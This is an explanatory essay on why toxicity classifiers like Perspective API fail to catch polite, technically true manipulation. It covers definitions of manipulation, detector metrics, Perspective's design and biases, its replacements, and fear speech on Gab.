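# Why toxicity classifiers miss civil manipulation in online text

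## What toxicity and manipulation are, and how a text detector is judged

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how rude or hostile text sounds. News sites use them to sort reader comments, and researchers use them to gauge the tone of far more posts than people could read. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service.

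Manipulation is, roughly, persuasion that bypasses or weakens a reader's reasoning. A polite paragraph of true sentences can leave readers believing something untrue, and a toxicity classifier will probably give it a low score. That score is correct because the paragraph is not toxic, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that the paragraph is harmless.

### Toxicity, incivility and intolerance

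*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw's description of its Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This definition covers a comment's tone and its likely effect on readers, but not whether the comment is true or what its writer is trying to achieve. Perspective gives each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

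The definition's prediction that toxic language drives readers away is doubtful. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers there while driving others away. The definition still works if it means language that people would *expect* to drive others away.

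Incivility is closely related to toxicity. In *Beyond Incivility*, the communication scholar Rossini treats incivility purely as a matter of tone. Her test is whether removing the swear word or name-calling would make a comment civil and leave its substance intact. If so, the comment was merely uncivil. Intolerance remains after such edits because it lies in the substance. Her example is the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, which contains no rude word to delete. She counts hate speech as the subtype of intolerance that expresses hatred of a group or sets out to humiliate its members. Toxicity is broader than intolerance because it covers rudeness to anybody about anything, but it is also narrower because a courteous proposal to strip people of their rights may not sound toxic.

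Rossini had coders label 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news stories from 2015, some from Facebook and some from the news sites. They marked 37.8 percent of the comments as uncivil and 7.8 percent as intolerant, and 48 percent of the intolerant comments were civil. A perfect incivility filter would therefore have missed nearly half of the intolerant comments, and about nine in ten of the comments it caught would have been uncivil but not intolerant.

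*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) applied the same distinction to 2,030 memes from a standard test collection for hate detection. Intolerance and incivility overlapped much more there. 37 percent of the memes were intolerant, but only 6 percent were both intolerant and civil, or about one intolerant meme in six. Because the collection is curated, the Brazilian figure is probably the better guide to ordinary comment threads, though neither figure should be generalized far beyond the material it came from.

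Intolerance differs from manipulation. Someone who openly argues for taking the vote from welfare recipients is intolerant but hides nothing, and may even give reasons. A polite tone is no evidence against either intolerance or manipulation. From here on, "civil" means only that a text is free of insult, profanity, threat and open hostility.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on what someone believes or does that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.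 Some manipulation involves no false belief, as when someone plays on another person's feelings to get a favour.

Coercion is not a form of persuasion. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours mean more commission, she is using rational persuasion. If she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, she is coercing the team, provided they have no acceptable alternative. If she makes that threat without the authority to carry it out, she is manipulating them through deception, because they are weighing options that do not exist.

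Philosophers disagree about what the cases that people call manipulative have in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), sorts most accounts into three families.

The first family of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis, and it leaves out guilt trips. A looser version that covers any influence that is not strictly rational also includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The second family treats manipulation as trickery: the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello well but fits nagging badly, since a nagged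 parent need not be under any illusion. The third family treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, which fits nagging well but Iago badly. Some philosophers have concluded that no single definition will cover every case.

The trickery account is the most useful of these for public posts. A stranger can write a headline that leaves readers with a false belief or a misplaced worry, but cannot pressure them by sulking or withdrawing friendship. Pressure matters more in private conversation.

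Even with a definition of manipulation, real messages can be hard to label because they mix it with rational persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and they describe a fitness coach who cites solid evidence about exercise while shaming the client's body. A program that must give everything the coach says a single label will be wrong about part of it.

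### Whether intent, concealment or a bad outcome is necessary

Three disputes in this literature matter a good deal to anyone who builds a detector, because a detector usually has only the text.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. For Susser and colleagues, a hidden influence is manipulation only if someone meant to hide it. Noggle's survey describes weaker requirements from Marcia Baron, who argues that recklessness about one's methods is enough, and Michael Klenk, who argues that it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows the target any reasons. Noggle also raises the case of an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever raises engagement. It may select tricks that nobody chose but that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them.

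If manipulation requires intent, two posts can be identical and only one of them manipulative, for example when a paid campaign writes a post and a worried parent copies it. No program that works from the words alone can tell them apart; the evidence has to come from accounts, timing or money. If manipulation does not require intent, labelling the text makes sense, but the parent's post then counts as manipulative too. Baron's and Klenk's middle position does not fully solve this problem, since carelessness, like intent, is a fact about the writer.

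Concealment is even more awkward. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is hidden influence, and they defend this view with two stories about martinis. In the first, friends parade drinks in front of someone who shouldn't drink. They don't count this as manipulation, because the temptation is open and the drinker makes the choice. In the second, friends know that someone worries about gaining weight, so they quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. On this view, that is manipulation because the plan is secret, even if the articles are accurate and the person ends up better off.

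The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though their targets notice them. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know they are being pressured either could not resist, which is coercion, or gave in to bad reasons, but many people will find this too simple.

If they are right, though, the most detectable material would be the least clearly manipulative. A program can most easily find features of wording such as loaded adjectives, capital letters and lurid appeals to fear, which an alert reader can find too. The hidden part (a purpose, or a missing fact) would not be on the page. But some influences are visible and still go unnoticed. Noggle mentions evidence that patients more readily choose an operation with a 90 percent survival rate than one with a 10 percent fatality rate. A program could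 learn to spot this kind of framing.

The last dispute is over whether manipulation depends on its outcome. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept": like deceiving someone, and unlike lying, it happens only if it works. Since success is hard to establish, they instead study "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, similarly distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changed course and was worse off for it. They note that the European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, since it bans only manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

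A text detector can at best find manipulative practices, and it must often do so without information about who wrote the text or why. Experiments are needed to test whether these attempts change minds. Under a rule like the EU's, a flagged text could be enough to open a case but not to decide it.

### How true sentences mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, in which someone passively leaves out relevant information. Because paltering uses true statements, it gives a fact-checker no false claim to find.

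A true statement can mislead because readers infer more than a text states. They assume that the writer has mentioned what matters, and they fill the gaps on that basis. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, takes from Chan and colleagues the point that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because soundness depends on what the sentences mean and not on what readers infer from their use. The survey treats this as a real limit of formal fact-checking. Formal checking does very well on arithmetic. VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed accounts, accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. But such a system cannot detect a false impression created by correct figures.

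An invented case illustrates the methods. A town opens a cycle lane on Mill Road. The road had thirty crashes in the year before the lane opened and twelve in the year after. Two of the twelve involved children. Traffic was somewhat lighter in the second year, and the council calls the scheme a success.

A writer who dislikes the lane can *select*, reporting only the crashes since it opened. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on recognising deception, lists this as cherry-picking, the presentation of favourable evidence only. The writer can also use *omission*, which the paper calls strategic omission, a true account built so that the missing facts lead to a false conclusion. Here the missing fact is the figure of thirty. *Implication* can depend on a single word. In "since the lane opened, there have been twelve crashes", "since" refers to time, but many readers will take it to mean that the lane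 caused the crashes.

The fourth method, *disproportionate emphasis*, works without omitting anything. An article can print both figures and then spend six paragraphs on one injured child. Adding missing context, the obvious remedy for the other tricks, doesn't help because all the facts are already there. The article directs the reader's attention to the wrong place, and misplaced attention is one of the faulty states of mind that the trickery account allows for.

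Every text leaves things out, so omission alone is not a warning sign. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions that a model found in news articles into eight types, such as missing background, missing comparisons and missing viewpoints. One type, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in misinformation. Misinformation was less likely to leave out who was responsible or how severe a danger was, presumably because it relies on blame and alarm. These counts depend on the model's judgement of what was missing, so the exact pattern should be treated with some caution. They still fit the common-sense view that an omission matters if the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion.

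To know what a text leaves out, one needs something to compare it with. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies news previews that are factually correct but mislead through what they omit. Each preview can be compared with its full article, but a lone comment under a news story has no fuller version to check it against.

### Four comments about a cycle lane

Toxicity and manipulation vary independently, so a text can be toxic, manipulative, both, or neither. The comments below are all about Mill Road. Every figure in them is correct, and each writer knows all the facts.

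| | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | "Thirty crashes the year before, twelve since. Can you idiots not read a bloody table?" | "Twelve crashes already. Only a selfish moron who wants dead kids would defend this lane." |
| **Civil** | "Crashes fell from thirty to twelve after the lane opened. Traffic was lighter too, so the lane may not deserve all the credit." | "There have been twelve crashes on Mill Road since the cycle lane opened, two of them involving children. The council calls the scheme a success." |

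A toxicity classifier that works as intended flags the top row. It catches one of the two manipulative comments, but only because that comment is also abusive. It also flags the rude commenter who gave the most useful figures in the thread.

A fact-checker who only tests each factual statement against the records flags none of the four comments, but would catch a wrong number if any of them contained one. Professional fact-checkers also look for misleading claims, and *SoK* counts claims that are technically true but misleading as part of their job. A fact-checker who looked up the previous year's crashes would object to both comments on the right.

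An ideal manipulation detector flags only the comments in the right-hand column. A real detector that works from wording would have a fair chance of catching the upper one, which offers readers a choice between opposing the lane and wanting dead children. It might also flag the rude but honest comment, if it has learned to treat an angry tone as a sign of manipulation. The civil comment on the right is much harder to catch, because the same two sentences would be a fair summary in a town where crashes rose from five to twelve after the lane opened. A detector can't tell from the wording which town the comment is about.

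### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone picks a threshold above which a text is flagged. Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, of which 50 are manipulative, a base rate of 5 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector flags 80 comments, 30 of which are manipulative.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are targets, here 30 out of 80, or 0.375. Recall is the share of target texts that the detector caught, 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.46. If the threshold is raised to 0.8 and the detector flags only 25 comments, 20 of them correctly, precision rises to 0.80, recall falls to 0.40 and F1 rises to 0.53. Whether the second setting is better depends on what happens to flagged comments. A site that deletes them will want high precision, while one that sends them to a moderator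 may accept more false alarms to catch more targets.

Accuracy, the share of all comments that the detector sorts correctly, is nearly useless here because a program that flags nothing gets 95 percent right, more than the detector's 93 percent at the lower threshold.

Precision depends on the base rate more than people tend to expect. On a sample in which half of the comments are manipulative, the same detector at the lower threshold still catches 60 percent of them and wrongly flags about 5 percent of the others, but its precision rises from 0.375 to 0.92. On a site where only one comment in two hundred is manipulative, precision falls to about 0.05, so nineteen flags in twenty are wrong. A precision figure from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a real platform. Perspective has a version of this problem, since Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set that was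 half toxic and half not.

A single summary figure can also hide whether a detector mostly misses harmful content or wrongly flags harmless content. Herrmann and colleagues trained an open model, LLaVA-1.6, to detect memes labelled "hateful". It wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the harmless memes but missed 75 percent of the hateful ones, yet its accuracy was 73 percent. When they trained and tested it on labels that separate tone from content, it missed 52 percent of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the rest. The targets differ slightly, so the comparison is not exact, but a second model's errors shifted in the same direction.

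All of these measures depend on an answer key, which usually comes from human annotators, and annotators disagree. Suppose two people each mark 50 of the 1,000 comments as manipulative, but only 25 of those are the same. They agree on 95 percent of the comments, nearly all of which both left unmarked. Two people who each marked 50 at random would agree on 90.5 percent. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here it is 0.045 ÷ 0.095, or 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. In the meme study, two experts agreed on incivility 88 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. One of them and a trained non-expert agreed 71 percent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.39.

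Reliable labels can still measure the wrong thing. An instrument has construct validity if it measures the concept its users say it measures. Hartmann and colleagues report a clear failure from a study in which Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, so choosing a different threshold would not have fixed the problem.

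The meme collection has a less obvious version of the same fault. Its "hateful" label covers 92 percent of the racist memes but only 35 percent of the politically intolerant ones, so a model can do well on the benchmark and still be poor at spotting attacks on political opponents. This error is more likely with manipulation than with most concepts, because annotators who see only the text can label only what it reveals, which will mostly be heated or loaded wording. A detector could match their labels perfectly and still fail to flag the polite comment about Mill Road.

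## Perspective API: how a toxicity score is made and where it goes wrong

Jigsaw built Perspective because news sites were receiving more comments than their moderators could read. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw's Conversation AI group and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The group concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations and set out to automate part of the moderator's job. Wikipedia and the New York Times worked with the group, and the Times contributed 16 million comments it had already moderated.

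A site sends Perspective the text of a comment, gets back one or more scores, and decides how to use them. It can warn the commenter before the comment goes up, sort a moderator's queue by score, or publish everything below a certain score without human review. Of these uses, automatic publication helps polite manipulative comments the most, because they score low and so no moderator reads them.

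### From raters' answers to a score

Every toxicity score starts with crowd raters, people who label comments online. The early raters placed comments on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017). For Civil Comments, a large archive of news-site comments, raters chose between very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) points out that they saw each comment without the one it replied to. Each comment usually had three to ten raters, and occasionally far more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. If seven out of ten call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data should score it at about 0.7.

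The civil comment about Mill Road reported twelve crashes since the cycle lane opened but left out the thirty in the year before. Ten raters would probably all call it not toxic, so its target would be 0. The rude commenter gave both figures but called other readers idiots, so eight of the ten raters might call that comment toxic, for a target of 0.8. The raters would be judging toxicity correctly in both cases.

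*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learns from such labels. The model takes in a comment as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters, so it needs no fixed list of words. At each position, it blends blocks of one to four bytes according to learned weights. This helps with disguised spellings such as "1d10t". A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then relates the blocks to one another, and a last layer converts the result into a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

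Training has two stages. The model first learns how people write by filling in short stretches deleted from ordinary text, half of it from the web and half from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then learns to match its scores to human toxicity labels on 38 million records, which are heavily skewed towards English.

Perspective's six main attributes are toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Severe toxicity is a stricter version of toxicity that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment that targets someone for their identity, and a threat states an intention to hurt someone. All six concern hostile or coarse language, not whether a comment is fair or accurate. Hartmann and colleagues report that most researchers keep only the toxicity score and convert it to a yes or no at a threshold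 such as 0.7, often without explaining the choice.

### The job Perspective does well

Lees and colleagues tested their new model on labelled comments from Perspective's own traffic. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. On English comments, the model already in service reached 0.974 and the new one reached 0.977. Both rank comments very well for a moderator who wants to see the worst ones first.

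Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* credits Perspective with letting the New York Times triple the number of articles open to comments. When a moderator makes the final decision, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of reading. The same error does much more harm if a site automatically deletes flagged comments or a researcher counts them as evidence.

Hartmann and colleagues, who are severe critics, concede that Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic conditions, although it still did badly in absolute terms. They also concede that its failures are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own bias tests. Closed competitors may be worse, but outsiders have much less evidence about them.

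Jigsaw's test labels came from people who answered the same kind of question as the training raters. The high AUC therefore shows that the model reproduces such answers, but not that the question is the right one for another purpose.

### Why the training cannot reward catching manipulation

Nobody asked the raters whether a comment was manipulative. This omission matters more than model size or the amount of training data, because training rewards a model only for matching the raters' answers.

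Lees and colleagues train the scoring layer with a standard measure of error called cross-entropy. For a comment with target *y* and score *p*, the error is −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]. The civil Mill Road comment has a target of 0, so its error is −ln(1 − *p*). A score of 0.05 gives an error of about 0.05. If a model detected the manipulation and scored the comment 0.60, the error would be 0.92, about eighteen times as large, and training would push the score back down. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the low score.

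An evaluation could miss this weakness if most of its manipulative comments were also abusive. The model would flag them for their insults and appear reasonably good at detecting manipulation.

Changing the question would help only partly. To label the civil comment correctly, raters would also need the council's crash records.

### Faults in how the score is built

Perspective also scores ordinary toxicity without information about who wrote a text, whom it addresses or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what makes language toxic. A message containing a slur can be an attack from a stranger or a joke between friends who have reclaimed the word, but it gets the same score either way.

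Jigsaw's published definition also differs from its instructions to raters. The definition says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave, but raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. The research group's own page, Conversation AI, likewise describes the score as similarity to comments that people called toxic "or" likely to make them leave. This looser rule could count a polite comment as toxic if it drives people away. It is unlikely to catch much manipulation, since a reader who has been misled has no particular reason to leave.

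Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly eighty English words, a limit that its documentation did not mention. A long post could therefore open politely and turn abusive after that point without affecting its score.

The score is also easy to misread as the probability that a comment is toxic, which depends on how common toxic comments are in the collection. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80 percent chance of toxicity, or odds of 4 to 1, on the half-toxic set that Jigsaw used to normalise scores, it would mean only about a 25 percent chance in the Civil Comments threads that Yue studied. Raters called 7.6 percent of those comments toxic, which is odds of about 0.08 to 1, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of about 0.33 to 1.

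Finally, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers that users could cite. Retraining made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it made old results hard to compare with new ones. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test language models. Some 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark.

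It can even be unclear which model produced a published score. Lees and colleagues launched their model in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the existing ones, including English, on older models for the time being. Critics who tested English comments in 2022 assumed they were testing the new model. They may have been right, but users had no version number to check.

### False alarms

Perspective has rated friendly swearing as toxic since its first year. In 2017, Motherboard found that "This is awesome" scored 3 percent and that adding an expletive before "awesome" raised the score to 98 percent. Jigsaw has since replaced that model, but a later version had the same problem. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it on 18 harmless comments that contained swear words, and it rated all 18 as toxic. Even a comment calling it "so freaking crazy" that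 someone had surfed a 40-foot wave scored 0.67.

This is probably because swearing usually accompanies hostility in comment sections. A model that treats an expletive as strong evidence of toxicity will be right most of the time, but it will mislabel comments from people who swear when they are pleased.

Identity terms cause a similar error. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, presumably because abusive comments often mention gay people. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to reduce it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. The later model did better, though unevenly. Lees and colleagues compared harmless sentences containing an identity term with toxic sentences without one. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", the AUC was 0.5 or lower, so a toxic sentence scored higher than a harmless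 one no more than half the time.

Perspective also gives disproportionately high scores to text in African-American English. Hartmann and colleagues note that academic classifiers have the same bias, and that nobody outside Jigsaw can determine what causes it in Perspective. The raters may have misread the dialect, or the dialect may have been common in the hostile comments they saw, but Jigsaw documented neither the raters' backgrounds nor their full instructions.

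Developers of large language models, including Google and DeepMind, have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. Because Perspective scores some dialects and identity terms too high, this filtering probably removed a good deal of harmless writing by the people toxicity filters are meant to protect.

Perspective can also give high toxicity scores to posts that object to hatred. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, scored 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter that researchers had labelled by hand. Among the posts about antisemitism, those that criticised it had higher median scores than those that endorsed it on every attribute tested except threat. A sentence that called the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79 for toxicity, while one that denied the Holocaust had happened scored 0.13.

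### Misses

Perspective has always had trouble with hostile content phrased as a calm statement of fact, a form Holocaust denial can take. Motherboard reported in 2017 that "women are not as smart as men" scored 4 percent. Piedras and colleagues later built SASS, a benchmark of 250 short examples in ten categories, around such cases. Eight of the categories contain comments that the researchers considered toxic but expected Perspective to miss.

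Perspective gave "Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" a score of 0.25, and an offer to keep someone's secret as long as they obeyed a score of 0.12. The second is blackmail, which is closer to coercion than to manipulation, but it shows how little menace Perspective detects when the wording is mild. In the gaslighting category, which covers attempts to make people doubt their own judgement, "You shouldn't think that way" scored 0.11. This example is much weaker because the same words could be kind advice to a friend, so a low score seems reasonable without more context.

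On SASS as a whole, Perspective had an F1 of 0.08 and caught only 5 percent of the comments that the researchers rated toxic. These figures don't show how often Perspective fails in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the comments to exploit its weaknesses. For 15 of the 25 comments in each category, they checked Perspective's scores as they wrote and aimed for comments it would get wrong. They also rated the comments themselves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, reached an F1 of 0.61 after seeing a few examples, but nobody had chosen the comments to fool GPT-3. On 1,000 tweets from an independent hate speech benchmark, GPT-3 did only slightly better than Perspective, with an F1 of 0.52 compared to 0.48.

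The antisemitism study better shows what Perspective misses in posts that people actually wrote. Antisemitic posts had median scores about twice as high as the others, but at a threshold of 0.5, Perspective still missed about a third of the explicit posts and more than half of the encoded ones. Encoded posts use stock figures such as a secret financial elite and never mention Jews.

Mihaljević and Steffen then replaced the words for Jews in 89 explicitly antisemitic posts with "globalist", a common code word. The number of posts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 69 to 49. Anyone trying to get past a filter could make the same change in seconds. The people who rated the training data may also have had trouble recognizing coded language. In one public Jigsaw dataset, 54 people gave an average toxicity rating of only 0.33 to a comment about "occultist blood suckers" and Zionists who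 wanted a world war.

Lees and colleagues found a related weakness in their own model. Even after extra training on covert toxicity, which includes subtle slights such as microaggressions, the best version reached an AUC of only 0.607. Extra training on hateful uses of emoji worked far better, producing 91 percent accuracy. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that this type of model learns to recognise new symbols for hostility more easily than implied meaning.

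The F1 of 0.33 that Gervais and colleagues found for congressional tweets is in some ways more damaging, because political incivility is much closer to toxicity than manipulation is. With that F1, four in five of Perspective's flags would be wrong if it had caught every uncivil tweet, or it would have missed four in five uncivil tweets if it had made no false flags. Politicians can be uncivil without sounding like angry commenters, so a tool for comment sections may not work on their tweets.

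### Jigsaw's classifiers for fearmongering and scapegoating

Jigsaw also looked beyond rudeness. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* lists early experimental attributes for obscenity, spam and attacks on another commenter. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, including one at Jigsaw, released about 44,000 comments labelled for subtler faults such as condescension and unfair generalisation. A comment can have either fault without containing insults, but neither fault amounts to manipulation.

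A later set of experimental classifiers comes much closer to targeting manipulation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups five of them under the name "persuasion": fearmongering, scapegoating, stereotyping, moral outrage and alienation. Jigsaw's team trained the experimental classifiers on human ratings of 11,973 comments. Three of the five closely match manipulation mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues describe, but the definitions differ.

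| | Jigsaw's experimental attribute | Mechanism of manipulation in El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Fearmongering** | Deliberately arouses fear or alarm about an issue | Exaggerates or invents dangers |
| **Scapegoating** | Blames someone for the faults of others | Unfairly blames a person or group for an outcome that mostly has other causes |
| **Alienation or othering** | Portrays someone as inferior or as not belonging, or sets "us" against "them" | Divides people into an in-group and an out-group |

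The difference matters most for fearmongering. An accurate flood warning fits Jigsaw's definition because it deliberately arouses alarm, even though it exaggerates nothing. A rater might decide that the civil Mill Road comment doesn't fit, because its flat tone doesn't seem meant to alarm anyone. Yet the comment treats twelve crashes as a sign of danger when crashes have fallen. To apply the stricter definition, a rater would have to know how large the danger really was.

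These classifiers match their raters well, with AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93. Yet the scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation correlated so strongly that Stray and colleagues averaged them. People who scapegoat are often outraged, so some overlap is natural. But all three classifiers may also rely heavily on an angry "us against them" tone, in which case they would miss a calmly made scapegoating argument.

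Stray and colleagues used the classifiers in a field experiment around the 2024 American presidential election. A browser extension reordered people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for several months. One version promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. Another also demoted posts with high persuasion or toxicity scores, using the formula *bridging* − ½ *persuasion* − ½ *toxicity*.

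The version with demotion reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.042 standard deviations. The effect of promotion alone was 0.015, too small to distinguish from zero. These results are mildly encouraging for ranking posts by more than rudeness, but the effect is small, the difference between the two versions could be due to chance, and the design cannot separate the effects of the persuasion scores from those of the toxicity scores. The study also measured how people felt about the other party, so it provides little evidence about whether the demoted posts were manipulative.

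### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. It stopped accepting usage requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Because nobody will be able to rerun old studies that used Perspective once it closes, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets.

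Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and some of the same errors. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Its labels cover toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content, but not manipulation.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, all variations on harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity. None covers manipulation. Hartmann and colleagues object that the default model name doesn't refer to a fixed version, so OpenAI could change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

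Unlike Perspective, Llama Guard, from Meta, and ShieldGemma, from Google, are language models that judge a text against a written policy. Developers can download them and keep using a particular version. Their standard policies barely cover manipulation. The first ShieldGemma covered sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate. Llama Guard 3 came slightly closer with a category for false information about how elections work, but that category would not cover a misleading message made of true statements.

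A user could replace the standard policy with one that forbids misleading selection of facts. This improves on Perspective, whose users could choose a threshold but could not change the concept being scored. However, the new policy would not give the model the facts a text leaves out, and it would need its own testing. Hartmann and colleagues add that people rarely track versions of their policy prompts more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model.

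Many researchers will probably ask a general-purpose language model to rate comments instead. Yue tested seven such models on news comments and found that all of them were too likely to rate a comment as toxic if it contained the word "you". Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a "you" and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent, respectively.

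An error like this can produce a false finding about how people behave. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 points in the human labels. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the false increase larger, although that comment should have supplied some of the context that Perspective lacked.

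### Why agreement between toxicity tools proves little

One way to check a replacement for Perspective is to compare its scores with Perspective's. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, a study of how removing toxic tweets changes political discussion, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) scored American political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint. The scores from the other two tools correlated strongly with Perspective's, which suggested that the study's results did not depend on one company's tool. The correlation does not show that all three tools measure harm.

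Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive, 50 are civil but manipulative and 850 are harmless. Three tools each give the abusive comments 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Their scores correlate perfectly even though all three miss the 50 manipulative comments, because errors that the tools share count as agreement. Real tools differ more than this, but Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so shared errors are likely.

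Habibi and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much a toxicity score depends on tone. They found that removing tweets that scored above 0.8 changed the mix of political content about as much as removing 4 of 67 topics at random. They then had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets in milder language without changing their message. Toxicity fell, and the mix changed less than when they removed the tweets.

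Rewording a comment while preserving its message is a sensible remedy for someone who is angry about a real problem, but it also preserves any manipulation in the message. "Only a selfish moron who wants dead kids would defend this lane" might become "It is hard to see how anyone who cares about children could support this lane." The second version would get a much lower toxicity score but still offer readers the same false choice.

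Agreement with human raters is a better test than agreement with another tool, but it can also mislead. Yue proves that a program could agree with the human labels at a very high kappa of 0.9 and still report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level to a rise of 1.65, depending on where the remaining errors occur. When all seven language models flagged the same share of comments as the human raters did, the two that agreed best with the raters distorted the trend most.

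## Fear speech on Gab: hostile messages in ordinary language

Hand-written test sentences can show that a toxicity classifier misses calm hostility, but not how much of it people post or how far it spreads. In *On the rise of fear speech in online social media* (2023), Saha, Garimella and colleagues tried to measure both on Gab, a social network with very loose moderation. They studied fear speech, text that presents a group as a danger. Their archive holds 21 million posts from October 2016 to July 2018, so the results describe one fringe platform in its first two years.

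### How fear speech differs from hate speech

The study takes its definition of fear speech from the legal scholar Antoine Buyse. Such speech aims to instil fear of people who share a race, religion, gender or similar attribute, and often fear for a group's existence. Hate speech means much the same as in Rossini's work, but also covers insults to a single person. Annotators could label a post as both.

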